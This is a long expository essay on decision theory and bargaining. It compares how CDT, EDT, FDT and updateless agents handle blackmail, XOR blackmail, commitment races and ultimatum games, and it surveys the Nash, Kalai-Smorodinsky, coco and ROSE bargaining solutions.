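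Leong suspected that any theory that does well on problems like this must do badly on others. Dai disagreed, arguing that if one theory handles these problems and another handles the rest, an agent could work out which kind it faces and use the right theory, and that this procedure would itself be a decision theory. But the agent would need to identify the kind of problem before computing the prediction, and would need beliefs good enough to do so correctly. Dai had sketched such a theory, UDT2, which he thought did better than UDT 1.1 on Drescher's problem, though he found it less elegant than he had hoped.

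## Blackmail and the policy of refusing to pay

A blackmailer predicts people in order to make money from them, unlike Newcomb's predictor, which gains nothing from its predictions. Suppose a blackmailer has a victim's private letters and demands 10 in hush money. If she refuses, he publishes them, which leaves her 50 worse off and him 5 worse off, because publication exposes him too. He would rather not publish after a refusal, so we assume he has made it impossible to back out. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the blackmailer has a computer program that, once started, publishes the secret unless the victim pays within 24 hours.

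A CDT agent who receives this threat pays, because her choice can't affect whether she was threatened and she would rather lose 10 than 50. An EDT agent also pays, because losing 10 is better news than losing 50.

Now suppose the blackmailer predicts the victim's policy with accuracy q and threatens only the people he expects to pay. A victim whose policy is to pay receives a threat with probability q, so she loses 10q on average. A victim whose policy is to refuse receives one only when he misjudges her, so she loses 50(1 − q). Refusing is better when

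50(1 − q) < 10q, which means q > 5/6.

At 99% accuracy, the payer loses 9.9 on average and the refuser loses 0.5. A CDT agent can calculate this too, so before the blackmailer studies her, she would give as much as 9.4 for a binding contract never to pay. Without the contract, she pays when threatened.

An updateless agent doesn't need the contract. She chooses the policy that costs least by her prior, which is to refuse if q is above 5/6, and she keeps to it with the threat in her hand. An FDT agent gets there by imagining that her decision procedure outputs "refuse". In that hypothetical the blackmailer has probably foreseen the refusal and left her alone. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that she should refuse even when she can see that he has misjudged her. In their example the demand is $1,000, the damage is $1,000,000, and the blackmailer always threatens payers, so refusing is better if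 he wrongly threatens refusers less than 0.1% of the time. At higher error rates the FDT agent pays. (The paper's own example of such a rate, 0.011%, looks like a slip for 0.11%.)

Their main argument is that agents who refuse lose less on average when the blackmailer predicts well. They also argue that if it is rational to bind yourself to refuse, it is also rational to refuse without the binding, which saves the trouble and expense of arranging it. Binding can also come too late. Soares and Fallenstein describe a blackmailer who has already copied an AI system's original source code by the time the system can modify itself. He demands $100 million and threatens a loss of $150 million. A CDT agent sees that modifying itself now can't affect the copy. If the threat is coming anyway, it would rather be free to pay, so it declines to bind itself, and on some assumptions it would spend $49 million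 to avoid being bound. An agent that treats the copy's choice as its own binds itself at once, because the copy will then do the same and the blackmailer will see that he won't be paid.

### A letter that brings bad news

XOR blackmail looks similar but works differently. The name comes from "exclusive or", the logical term for exactly one of two things being true. In the original version, by Soares and Fallenstein, an AI system that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who never lies and predicts the system perfectly finds out whether the scandal is real, then sends a letter asking for $100 million in either of two cases: there is no scandal and the system will pay, or there is a scandal and the system won't pay. The letter also explains this setup to the system.

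An EDT agent that receives the letter pays because, given the letter, paying means there is no scandal and the agent loses $100 million, while refusing means there is one and the agent loses $150 million. But paying doesn't prevent a scandal. An agent with a policy of paying gets the letter whenever there is no scandal, so on average it loses 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million, or $100.2 million. An agent with a policy of refusing loses an average of 0.004 × $150 million, or $0.6 million.

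Defenders of EDT often say that an agent who knows her own inclinations well won't treat her act as further evidence about the world. This defence can work in the smoking case, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that it fails here, because the letter makes paying evidence of good news however well the agent knows herself.

CDT and FDT agents both refuse to pay, and they differ only over what would have happened if they had paid. If there is a scandal, the CDT agent thinks the letter would still have come and the perfect predictor would have been wrong, while the FDT agent thinks no letter would have come. An updateless agent that reasons evidentially also refuses, because it evaluates its policy before any letter arrives, when the policy is no evidence about whether there is a scandal.

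This letter contains no threat, since the researcher can't cause or prevent the scandal. No policy the researcher adopts could make paying worthwhile, so the case for refusing doesn't depend on what the agent expects the researcher to do, whereas in ordinary blackmail it can depend on what the agent expects of the blackmailer.

### Is it rational to refuse once the threat has come?

Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal, calls the theory's advice on blackmail insane. In *On Functional Decision Theory* he imagines a secret that would ruin you and a blackmailer who wants one dollar, once. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible. You are certain that you will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing sends no useful signal. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. An FDT agent refuses because people who refuse are seldom blackmailed,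 but he can't see how that is relevant to someone who has already been threatened and can no longer avoid being blackmailed.

The demand for only $1 makes Schwarz's example vivid, but it also means the blackmailer must be a more accurate predictor for an FDT agent to refuse. If ruin is as bad as losing $1 million, she refuses only if the blackmailer errs less than about once in a million cases. But Schwarz can stipulate a blackmailer that accurate, and then she does accept ruin to save a dollar.

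He also has a more technical complaint. FDT evaluates refusing by what happens if the decision procedure outputs "refuse". If the predictor is perfect, no threat then comes, so the agent never refuses anything. FDT therefore evaluates the act entirely by situations in which nobody performs it. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably accept this description, but it shows how far FDT has moved from the usual question of what would happen if I did this.

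Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that refusing to pay gets better results, and Schwarz replies that this depends on whom we compare. Those who pay do better among people who already face a threat, but if the blackmailer predicts well, those who would refuse do better among all the people he might have threatened. Schwarz accepts that an engineer designing an agent for a whole lifetime should make the second comparison, but he doesn't accept that it determines what the agent should choose once threatened.

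One reader answered that the cases in which CDT agents do better are logically impossible, because a perfect predictor would never have threatened an FDT agent. If the predictor is imperfect, the reader said, such cases are possible but rarer than those in which FDT agents do better. Schwarz replied that he had meant imperfect predictors, and he agreed that FDT agents do better on average. He thought a better test was which theory does well across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agent came to face them, though he couldn't prove that either.

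Another reply, from a LessWrong commenter, was that the victim can't assume she is real. She may be the hypothetical victim in the blackmailer's prediction, and probably is if she is disposed to refuse. Schwarz answered that he was sure he was real and that nothing he did could make him hypothetical. He seems right, because a blackmailer can predict someone well without creating anything that thinks it is that person. The case for refusing is stronger if the victim admits that she is real and unlucky, and refuses because refusing was the best policy.

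Schwarz later moved partway toward this view. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* (2022), he is sympathetic to the idea that an ideally rational agent needs to be able to bind its future self. An agent that had bound itself to take one box would do so, but it would be carrying out a plan like an automaton rather than making a decision. In blackmail cases, this leaves little practical disagreement about a victim who foresees the threat. Both sides want her to be someone who won't pay, but they disagree about whether to call her refusal a rational decision.

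They still disagree about threats she didn't foresee. An agent could adopt a general policy beforehand of behaving like the agents who do well, but Schwarz doubts that this helps unless the agent knows which problems lie ahead. In a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon fills the opaque box only for people who would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes here, since the choice doesn't affect what is in them. People who would have taken both in the original problem get $1,001,000, and people who would have taken one get $1,000.

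Yudkowsky and Soares had already set aside problems that punish an agent for what it would do in some other problem, on the grounds that no decision theory is safe from them. Excluding these problems is reasonable for comparing theories, but it doesn't help someone choosing a disposition, who needs to know how often she will meet each kind of demon. A reader of Schwarz's post argued that in everyday life we often meet people who reward trustworthy characters and very rarely meet vengeful demons. Schwarz replied that real people also care about integrity, reputation and punishing unfairness, so puzzles about purely selfish agents may be less common than they seem.

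He had used such motives similarly in *On Functional Decision Theory*. If the victim would get enough satisfaction from taking the blackmailer down with her (worth more than 40 in the example above), a CDT agent with her preferences refuses to pay, and a blackmailer who is good at predicting this leaves her alone. A defender of FDT would point out that this changes the problem instead of solving it. Designing an agent with such motives could still work, as could giving it surrogate goals, which provide the blackmailer with something harmless to threaten.

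### When the blackmailer has a policy too

The blackmailer in the FDT paper follows a fixed rule of making threats only when he is confident of payment. In effect, he is part of the environment, and the victim is the only player. As far as Yudkowsky and Soares can tell, choosing whole policies instead of single acts matters only in problems with several agents, so their paper leaves it aside. Blackmail becomes such a problem when the blackmailer is capable, because he can choose a policy too.

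The blackmailer chooses between threatening everyone and threatening only the people he expects to pay. The table gives his payoff first and the victim's second, assuming he predicts perfectly.

| | Victim's policy: pay | Victim's policy: refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Threaten everyone | 10, −10 | −5, −50 |
| Threaten only predicted payers | 10, −10 | 0, 0 |

The bottom right cell is a Nash equilibrium. If the victim switched to paying, she would lose 10, and if the blackmailer started threatening her anyway, he would lose 5. The top left cell is an equilibrium too. If the victim switched to refusing, she would lose 50 instead of 10, and the blackmailer already gets 10, the most he can get. The other two cells are not equilibria.

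The equilibrium with threats looks easy to dismiss only because the blackmailer's predictions in this table are perfect, so threatening everyone never earns him more than being selective and earns him less against a refuser. If he is right 90% of the time, a selective blackmailer fails to threaten a tenth of the payers, so he averages 9 against a payer, while a blackmailer who threatens everyone gets 10. Against a refuser he still does better to be selective, losing 0.5 on average instead of 5. The victim's best reply to a selective blackmailer is still to refuse, which costs her 5 on average, compared with 9 for paying. Both equilibria therefore remain, and each player would now do worse by switching strategy in either one.

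Being updateless doesn't determine which equilibrium the players reach, because each player's best policy depends on their prior about the other, as in Chicken. At 90% accuracy, the victim should refuse only if she thinks the chance that the blackmailer threatens everyone is below 1/11. The blackmailer should threaten everyone if he thinks the chance that she refuses is below 2/11. If both are confident that the other will give way, he threatens, she refuses, and they get −5 and −50 respectively, the worst outcome in the table.

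The reasoning that supports refusing to pay also supports making the threat. The victim reasons that if she never pays, nobody will bother to threaten her, while the blackmailer reasons that if he threatens people regardless of how they are disposed to respond, they will see this and pay. Neither policy harms the agent who adopts it, as long as the other side believes in it and responds sensibly.

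The mathematician Stuart Armstrong worked through a case in which the blackmailer wins. *The Blackmail Equation* (2010), which he based on a model of Yudkowsky's, concerns a baron who threatens to reveal his affair with a countess unless she gives him 10. Each would lose 100 if he revealed it. The countess chooses only whether to pay, while the baron chooses a tactic, which is a rule for what he does in either case. He assumes that whichever tactic he chooses, the countess will work it out and take it as given. If his tactic is to stay silent whatever she does, she keeps her money and both get 0. If it is to reveal the affair only if she doesn't pay, she pays, so he chooses that tactic. He never has to carry out the threat, so it doesn't matter how much it would hurt him. Armstrong illustrates this by having the baron also threaten to burn down his own palace.

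All this depends on which agent treats the other's tactic as fixed. Armstrong calls the baron's position a superior epistemic vantage, and notes that two agents can't each hold it over the other. If the countess could make her policy depend on the baron's tactic, and he had to take that policy as given, she would refuse all blackmail and he would stay silent. Armstrong also imagines that the countess's brother, an archduke, has the same advantage over the baron and promises to shoot him if he blackmails her. The advantage comes from how the two programs are written, and Armstrong says these programs would do badly against agents in general and might run forever.

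Readers immediately asked why the countess couldn't have committed herself never to pay. One answered that whoever commits first wins, and another that "first" means nothing for agents whose source code already fixes what they will do. This dispute grew into the literature on commitment races. The most careful proposal in the discussion was that the countess should pay only blackmailers who would have threatened her even if they were certain she would refuse. She should still refuse any who had become like that, or whom someone else had made like that, to take advantage of her willingness to pay. Otherwise every blackmailer would have a reason to become indiscriminate. But to apply this exception, she has to know both the blackmailer's policy and how he came to have it.

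Refusing is even harder when the blackmailer threatens a whole group. In *Blackmail, continued* (2014), Armstrong endorses always resisting blackmail, and saying so publicly, as a rule of thumb, but he points to plea bargaining in the United States as a difficulty. Prosecutors threaten defendants with enormous sentences to get them to plead guilty to something smaller, and occasionally they have to put a defendant who refuses on trial and get such a sentence.

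The example above shows why this can work. Suppose a blackmailer can't tell refusers from payers and threatens everyone. If a fraction r refuse, he makes 10(1 − r) − 5r per person, which is positive until two thirds refuse. A single refuser loses 50 and protects nobody, though the whole group would be safe if more than two thirds refused. Updateless agents that run the same program would all refuse, but a mixed group needs some other way to coordinate.

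### Telling a threat from an offer

If the best policy is to refuse threats, an agent has to distinguish them from other demands for money. Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss a puzzle from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a driver finds someone dying in the desert. She will take him to the city if he promises to pay her $1,000 when they arrive, and she can detect lies with 99% accuracy. CDT and EDT agents wouldn't pay once they were safe, so she usually leaves them to die. She usually rescues FDT agents, because they would pay. FDT therefore recommends paying the driver but refusing the blackmailer, because an agent known to pay is more likely to be rescued but also more likely to be blackmailed.

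This suggests defining threats and offers relative to a baseline, which is what the other party would do if it were certain that you wouldn't pay. A demand is a threat if refusing it leaves you worse off than the baseline. It is an offer if refusing leaves you at the baseline and accepting leaves you better off. In the desert, the baseline is that the driver goes on without you, so her demand is an offer. With the selective blackmailer, the baseline is that nothing happens, so his demand is a threat.

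The same demand can be blackmail or an offer, depending on the blackmailer's incentives. Suppose a newspaper will pay for the letters, so the blackmailer gains 3 by publishing them instead of losing 5. He still says "pay me 10 or I publish", but he would now publish even if he were certain that the victim would never pay, so a reputation for refusing no longer protects her. She loses 50 if she refuses and 10 if she pays, so an updateless victim pays, and by the definition he has made her an offer. His demand is still nasty, but the definition is meant to pick out only the demands that a policy of refusal can deter.

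The baseline also depends on when we start counting. Suppose the blackmailer first had to spend 6 to get the letters. If he expects the victim to pay, he gets them, because he would make 4 overall. If he expects her to refuse, he doesn't bother, because he would lose 3 even after selling them to the newspaper. His demand is an offer if we count from when he has the letters, but a threat if we count from before he went looking for them. Whether refusing is the better policy depends on whether he could predict her response before he went looking.

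The victim often can't tell what the baseline is. A doctor on a plane who demands a fee before treating a sick passenger is making a threat if she would otherwise have helped for free, and an offer if she would have stayed in her seat. The passenger can't tell which, and the doctor has a reason to claim she would have stayed in her seat. Blackmailers likewise have a reason to claim they would publish anyway.

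The hardest case for the definition is the blackmailer who threatens everyone. He would threaten the victim and publish even if he were certain she would refuse, so her baseline is −50 and his demand counts as an offer. To call it a threat, we have to ask whether he would have adopted his policy if nobody ever paid. The countess's exception for blackmailers who became indiscriminate on purpose depends on the same question. An agent told to refuse all threats therefore can't use that rule to choose between the two equilibria in the table, because it can't identify a threat until it has settled whose policy was a response to whose.

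The same difficulty arises in ordinary haggling. Suppose a vase is worth 20 to its owner and 50 to a buyer, and the owner binds himself to accept nothing below 45. If he had been certain that the buyer would never pay more than 35, he would have sold it to her for 35, and she would have gained 15. If she refuses his price, she gains nothing, so by this standard his price is a threat. But if she binds herself to pay no more than 35, her limit is a threat too, because she would have paid 45 if she had been certain he would never accept less. To say which of them is making the threat, we would first need to know what price each was entitled to expect.

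## Bargaining solutions and the choice of a fair split

Economists' standard answer is that the vase should sell for 35. A sale creates a total gain of 30, and at a price of 35 the owner and the buyer each get 15 of it. If each is entitled to 15, the owner's price of 45 is a threat and the buyer's limit of 35 isn't. The mathematician John Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), derived this even split from a few general principles. Other economists have started from slightly different principles and reached different splits.

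### Two proofs of what is fair

A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one of the outcomes the parties could agree on. Its inputs are the feasible pairs of payoffs and the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if bargaining fails. The parties can agree to choose between two outcomes by lottery, so the feasible set includes every weighted average of the payoff pairs in it. Nash assumed that the parties are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's tastes. He also assumed that neither can affect the other's welfare without the other's consent, so his first theory excludes blackmail.

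His rule follows from four axioms:

- Efficiency: the rule never picks an outcome if another would be better for both parties.
- Scale invariance: changing the units or the zero point of one party's utility doesn't change the outcome.
- Symmetry: if the situation looks the same from both sides, both get the same payoff.
- Independence: removing outcomes that the rule didn't pick doesn't change what it picks.

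Only one rule satisfies all four. If the disagreement point is (d1, d2), it picks the feasible pair (x, y), with neither party below its disagreement payoff, that maximises

(x − d1) × (y − d2).

When the parties can pay each other, this rule gives them equal gains in money, as with the vase. In Chicken it recommends the shared coin, worth 2 to each driver, provided that failing to agree gives both drivers the same payoff. Without money, the gains can look unequal. In one of Nash's examples, Bill and Jack barter a few possessions, and under the rule Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5, but this doesn't mean Bill did better, because each man's units are arbitrary.

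Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, chose another set of four axioms and got another rule. The two rules have the first three axioms in common, as Rachmilevitch explains in *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*, and only the fourth separates them. In place of independence, Kalai and Smorodinsky have monotonicity. It implies that if new outcomes become available and neither party's best possible payoff changes, neither party ends up worse off. Their rule starts from the most each party could get without pushing the other below the disagreement point. Call these amounts b1 and b2. The rule picks the efficient outcome at which both parties get the same fraction of their largest possible gain:

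(x − d1) / (b1 − d1) = (y − d2) / (b2 − d2).

Suppose Alice and Bob both get 0 if they fail to agree. With Alice's payoff written first, the best available outcomes run along a flat line from (0, 10) to (5, 10), then along a straight line down to (10, 0). Nash's rule picks (5, 10), where the product of their payoffs is highest, at 50. Each could get at most 10, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule picks the point where their payoffs are equal, about (6.67, 6.67).

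Bob can prove that (5, 10) is fair. If the outcomes ran in one straight line from (0, 20) to (10, 0), measuring Bob's payoff in units twice as large would make the situation symmetric. Efficiency and symmetry would then give each party 5 in the new units, which is (5, 10) in the old ones. Removing every outcome that gives Bob more than 10 leaves the real situation. The rule hadn't picked any of the removed outcomes, so (5, 10) is still fair.

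Alice can prove that (6.67, 6.67) is fair. If the outcomes ran in straight lines from (0, 10) to (6.67, 6.67) and then to (10, 0), the situation would also be symmetric, and each party would get 6.67. Adding the missing outcomes up to the corner at (5, 10) doesn't change either party's best possible payoff, so neither should get less than before. Only (6.67, 6.67) gives both of them at least 6.67. Under Nash's rule, Alice would drop from 6.67 to 5 because more outcomes had become available, even though she could now get at least as much as before for any given payoff to Bob.

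Both proofs are valid, so Alice and Bob have to argue about the axioms. Alice can say that the outcomes Bob's proof removes were his bargaining chips, and that someone who loses all his bargaining chips should expect a worse deal. Bob can say that a fair split shouldn't depend on whether the description of the problem includes outcomes nobody would choose. Neither point seems decisive to me or to the economists who have argued about this for fifty years.

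If Alice gets 6.67, Bob can get at most 6.67, so the two demands can't both be met, and if both hold out they get nothing. Proposing more axioms only adds competing rules. In *Rational Bargaining*, Peitler (2023) finds that neither rule's choices match what an agent with consistent preferences over gambles would most prefer. His own axioms lead to relative utilitarianism, which rescales each party's utility to run from 0 to 1 and maximises the sum. In this example it selects the split Bob demands, since 0.5 + 1 is more than 0.67 + 0.67.

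### How threats enter

Both rules take the disagreement point as given, but capable parties can often change it. Suppose Alice gains the power to make Bob lose 50 if they fail to agree, which moves the disagreement point to (0, −50). The possible agreements stay the same, but Nash's rule now maximises x × (y + 50) and gives (10, 0), the best possible agreement for Alice. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves to (8.75, 2.5).

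Nash extended his theory to such cases in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953). Each party first chooses a threat, which it must carry out if they don't agree. The two threats determine the disagreement point, and the parties then apply his original rule. In a 1950 version for the RAND Corporation, he described two ways to derive the solution, one from axioms and one from a model of the negotiation as a game.

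The calculation is simplest when the parties can pay each other and their utilities rise in step with money. Each then gets its disagreement payoff plus half of what an agreement adds. If V is the best joint total, the first party gets

d1 + ½(V − d1 − d2) = ½V + ½(d1 − d2).

The first party therefore wants threats that make d1 − d2 as large as possible, and the second wants it as small as possible. This makes choosing threats a zero-sum game, in which one side gains exactly what the other loses, and every finite zero-sum game has a definite value.

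Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, turned this into a formula, which they call the coco value (for "cooperative-competitive"). If A and B are the two players' payoffs, the first player gets

½ × the largest possible A + B, plus ½ × the value of the zero-sum game with payoff A − B.

*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011) points out that both parts are quick to compute. In Kalai and Kalai's main example, two hot-dog sellers each choose between a beach with 100 customers and an airport with 40, and split the customers if they choose the same place. The first seller makes $1 per customer and the second makes $2. Together they earn the most, $240, when the second works at the beach and the first at the airport. If they can't agree, both go to the beach and make $50 and $100. The coco value gives them $95 and $145, so the second seller pays the first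 $55 to work at the airport.

The threat in this example is ordinary competition, unlike the blackmailer's. He can make his victim lose 50 by losing 5 himself, so the difference game is worth 45 to him. The best joint total is 0, which they get if he stays silent. Under the coco value, the victim therefore has to pay him 22.5, more than twice what he asked for.

Kalai and Kalai see it as an advantage of the coco value that it ignores threats that would hurt the threatener more than the target. The baron who would lose as much as the countess if he revealed their affair gets nothing, and threatening to burn down his own palace doesn't help him. But any threat that would hurt the target more than the threatener earns the threatener half the difference. An agent that expects others to use the coco value should therefore look for ways to hurt them that do little harm to itself. Diffractor's *Less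 Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* gives the example of an action that costs an agent nothing but that the other party would pay $1,000 to avoid. Just having that action available is worth $500 to the agent.

### The axiom that rewards threats

Kalai and Kalai prove that, when both players know the whole game, the coco value is the only rule that satisfies five axioms. A rule that doesn't reward threats must therefore violate at least one of them. Diffractor gives up the axiom that gaining an extra action never makes a player worse off. In Chicken, a driver whose car has no steering wheel gets 5, just as Kosoy's rock did. If his car has a steering wheel, his opponent can ask him to take turns. It seems right that the extra option hurts him. The coco value gives both drivers 2 with or without the wheel, because the opponent can always threaten to crash.

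There is a good argument for the axiom, though. Kalai and Kalai describe two neighbours who share a lawn. If exactly one of them waters it, that neighbour gets 1 and the other gets 5. Otherwise both get 0. The coco value gives them 3 each. Suppose one neighbour's sprinkler breaks. If the other then watered the lawn for her own sake, she would get 1 and he would get 5. A rule that accepted this split would give each neighbour a reason to break his own sprinkler first. The neighbour who can still water could also counter by leaving her gardener irrevocable instructions to water only if the other pays $4. Because the coco value stays at 3 each, it removes the reward for disabling oneself, but it also rewards people for arming themselves.

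Diffractor's first repair was to change the fallback. If bargaining fails, the parties play a correlated equilibrium, which is a joint plan that may use a shared coin and from which neither gains by deviating alone. If they agree, they split the gains over that fallback evenly. This works against blackmail. When the blackmailer can't win anything by threatening, he prefers silence to publishing, so the fallback is (0, 0) and he gets nothing. It doesn't settle Chicken, because "first driver straight", "second driver straight" and a shared coin flip between them are all correlated equilibria, and any of them could be the fallback.

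A reader also objected that the repair dismisses a threat because nobody would want to carry it out once bargaining had failed, and updateless agents reject that kind of reasoning. Such an agent can choose the policy of going straight if bargaining fails, and may benefit from it. This seems to me the deeper problem, because it applies to any rule that tries to separate sincere fallbacks from strategic ones.

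### The ROSE value

Diffractor's next proposal was the ROSE value, short for "random-order surplus extraction". It starts with two players who can pay each other. One of them, chosen at random, has the initiative and commits to a move. The rule assumes that the other would respond purely in its own interest. The first player offers to pay the second just enough to choose the response with the highest joint total instead. With a given move, the first player can therefore extract

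(best joint total, given the move) − (the most the second player could get alone, given the move),

and it commits to the move that makes this largest. The second player then makes an offer of its own. It guarantees the first player that amount, proposes the best joint outcome in the whole game, and keeps the rest. Averaging over who has the initiative, each player gets

½ × best joint total + ½ × (the most I can extract − the most you can extract).

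The ROSE value has the same form as the coco value, but a player no longer gains by hurting the other. If the blackmailer commits to publishing, the joint total is −55 and the victim gets −50, so he extracts −5. He does better by staying silent and extracting 0, and his ROSE value is 0. If a newspaper would pay him enough that he gained 3 by publishing, his ROSE value would be 3, the amount he gives up by staying silent, while his coco value would be 26.5.

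Diffractor proves a general version of this result. If every player gets buttons that destroy any amount of the others' utility up to some limit, and can press them alongside any other move without reducing their own utility, nobody's ROSE value changes. Pressing a button lowers the joint total and the victim's best selfish payoff by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same. In the special case where one player acts and the other can only pay, the ROSE value is also the only rule that satisfies five plausible axioms, including resistance to such buttons. Diffractor has no equally satisfying proof for two-player games in general.

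The theorem covers only buttons that do the same damage whatever the victim does. Suppose Bob has 10 and can keep it or give it to Alice. The ROSE value leaves him with all 10, even if Alice has a button that costs him 10 in either case. Now suppose her button costs him 10 only if he keeps the money. If she has the initiative, she commits to pressing it, Bob may as well hand over the money, and she gets 10. If he has the initiative, he keeps it. The average is 5 each, so the conditional threat earns her 5. The ROSE value is still an improvement on the coco value, because making the button more destructive earns her nothing extra.

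Resisting threats also has drawbacks. In the lawn example, the ROSE value is 3 each while both sprinklers work, but if one neighbour breaks his, he gets 5 and the other gets 1. The rule brings back the incentive that Kalai and Kalai wanted to remove. A baker who has already baked a loaf and can only hand it over or throw it away gets almost nothing for it, since he loses nothing by parting with it. He can cover his costs by making the deal before he bakes, but then the answer depends on when bargaining starts, just as it did when the blackmailer had to buy the letters. It also depends on which moves we include in the game. If the vase's owner can only keep it or hand it over, its ROSE price is 20, and the buyer takes the whole gain. If each side can also bind itself to a price, the ROSE price is 35.

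These calculations assume that both players know every available move and every payoff. Diffractor leaves open how to extend the rule to players with private information or different priors. The calculations also need a common scale for the two utilities, which money provides. Without money, the rule uses an invented currency whose exchange rate comes from the slope of the frontier at the proposed outcome. On the sloping part of Alice and Bob's frontier, Bob loses 2 units for each unit Alice gains. If Alice has the initiative, she claims 10 and leaves Bob 0. If Bob has it, he claims 10 and leaves Alice 5. The average is (7.5, 5), which lies on the frontier, so the rule selects it.

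| Rule | If failure gives (0, 0) | If failure gives (0, −50) |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | (5, 10) | (10, 0) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (6.67, 6.67) | (8.75, 2.5) |
| ROSE | (7.5, 5) | (7.5, 5) |

The ROSE outcome doesn't change when Alice acquires her threat, because the disagreement point affects the outcome only if it limits how much a party could claim. But some bargaining problems have several ROSE outcomes, and the players then have to bargain over which to choose.

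### Why expect the other side to use the same rule?

An axiomatic proof shows that anyone who accepts certain axioms must accept a certain split, but Alice can't infer from it what Bob will demand. Suppose each names a payoff, and they get what they named if the two payoffs are compatible and nothing otherwise. Every point on the sloping part of the frontier is then a Nash equilibrium. If Alice is sure that Bob will insist on 10, she does best to ask for 5, whichever axioms she finds convincing.

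Kalai and Kalai accept much of this. They note that games with binding contracts have many equilibria, and they offer the coco value as a focal point, an outcome that players might settle on because it stands out. Which outcome stands out can depend on facts not captured in the payoffs. If one neighbour owns the lawn and the other only enjoys looking at it, the payoffs can be the same as before, but Kalai and Kalai think it may seem unfair for the owner to charge for watering her own grass. Diffractor has not derived the ROSE value from assumptions about how agents behave either.

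A society can solve the problem by settling on a norm. Tatur (2024), in *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, asks which norms are easiest to sustain when people can impose other outcomes at a cost. The answer may be Nash's rule, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, an equal split of the money or something else, depending on what people can do and what it costs them. A norm gives members of one society a reason to expect a particular split from each other, but it gives much less guidance to agents from different societies or to two AI systems built by different companies.

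Alice and Bob could instead bargain over which rule to use. Suppose they rule out any outcome that gives either party more than it has demanded, then apply their rules again to what remains. Bob's rule still picks (5, 10), because removing outcomes it didn't pick never changes its choice. Alice's rule now picks about (5.71, 8.57), and a round later about (5.33, 9.33). Her rule's picks converge on his, which is an argument for Nash's rule if both parties have already accepted the procedure. But Alice can foresee this result, and her axioms don't require her to start the procedure.

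Being updateless doesn't help her choose, because her best policy depends on her prior about Bob, as it did in Chicken and blackmail. She should insist on 6.67 rather than settle for 5 if she thinks there is less than a 1/4 chance that he will insist on 10. If each is confident that the other will settle, both insist and get nothing, unless one of them has a better reply to an excessive demand than accepting it or refusing it outright.

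## Answering unfair demands by refusing some of the time

In Slepnev's number-writing game, two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise both get nothing. One player is a human, and the other is a UDT agent that can simulate him perfectly. Soares and Fallenstein imagine the human reasoning that if he writes 9, the agent will predict this and write 1. He writes 9, and the agent does write 1.

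A proof-based UDT agent can't avoid this. It simulates the human and proves that he writes 9, and then the most it can prove it will get is $1. The human, like the weak predictor in Drescher's problem, can foresee this without running the agent's program. This is the stupid winner paradox from Slepnev's list of open problems, so called because the player who is much worse at predicting gets nine times as much.

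The game is close to Chicken, since the best reply to someone who won't give way is to give way. In the discussion of *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, one reader said that God would lose at Chicken because he would know that his opponent wasn't going to swerve. The human can also exploit a less accurate predictor. In another comment's version, with numbers from 0 to 3 and a total of $3, asking for $2 beats safely asking for $1 as long as the agent predicts the human correctly more than half the time. If the agent gave way less than half the time, asking for $2 would earn the human less on average than asking for $1.

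### A rock with $9 painted on it

*LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* replaces the human with a rock that has $9 painted on it. An agent using logical decision theory (LDT), Yudkowsky's name for the family that includes UDT and FDT, asks for $1 when it meets the rock, so the rock gets $9. Two identical LDT agents average at most $5 each, by symmetry. The essay also argues that every decision theory does worse than some rival against some opponent.

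An agent can't use this trick by turning itself into a rock, because its opponent could refuse to give way to a rock that someone had made in order to get $9, just as the countess could refuse blackmailers who had become indiscriminate on purpose. The $9 is assured only if the rock is natural.

*Ultimatum Game* (Yudkowsky, 2016) makes the same distinction, using a game in which one player proposes a split of $10 and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. A farmer shouldn't turn down a field because it yields an unfairly small amount of grain, but a robot that someone designed to demand $9 shouldn't get it every time. People seem to make a similar distinction. Yudkowsky cites experiments in which people were far more willing to accept $2 if they knew that the proposer couldn't have offered more.

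### Refusing just often enough

A CDT agent in the ultimatum game accepts $1, because $1 is better than nothing, so a proposer who knows this offers $1. An updateless responder can do much better against a CDT proposer who simulates her. If her policy is to refuse anything below $9, he learns this from the simulation and offers $9. When both players are updateless, neither has an obvious way to bind itself before the other. Yudkowsky says that nobody has derived a solution to this case from any plausible formal system, and he offers an informal rule instead.

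The idea behind it comes from Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013). In its example, two agents that know each other's source code play four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs slightly different from those used here. They get 12 each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they always defect. One agent will agree only to a deal that lets it defect once while the other always cooperates, giving it 14 and the other 9. Yudkowsky thinks the other agent should obviously refuse, even though 9 is better than 8, because otherwise anyone who could read its code would offer it nothing else.

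Now suppose the first agent sincerely believes that a fair split is 13 for itself and 11 for the second agent. Accepting that split would still reward people for having biased ideas of fairness. But the second agent can safely accept a deal that gives the first agent 11 and itself 10. It thinks a fair deal would have given the first agent 12, so the first agent has ended up with less by insisting. Yudkowsky's principle is to accept an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would have done under a fair one.

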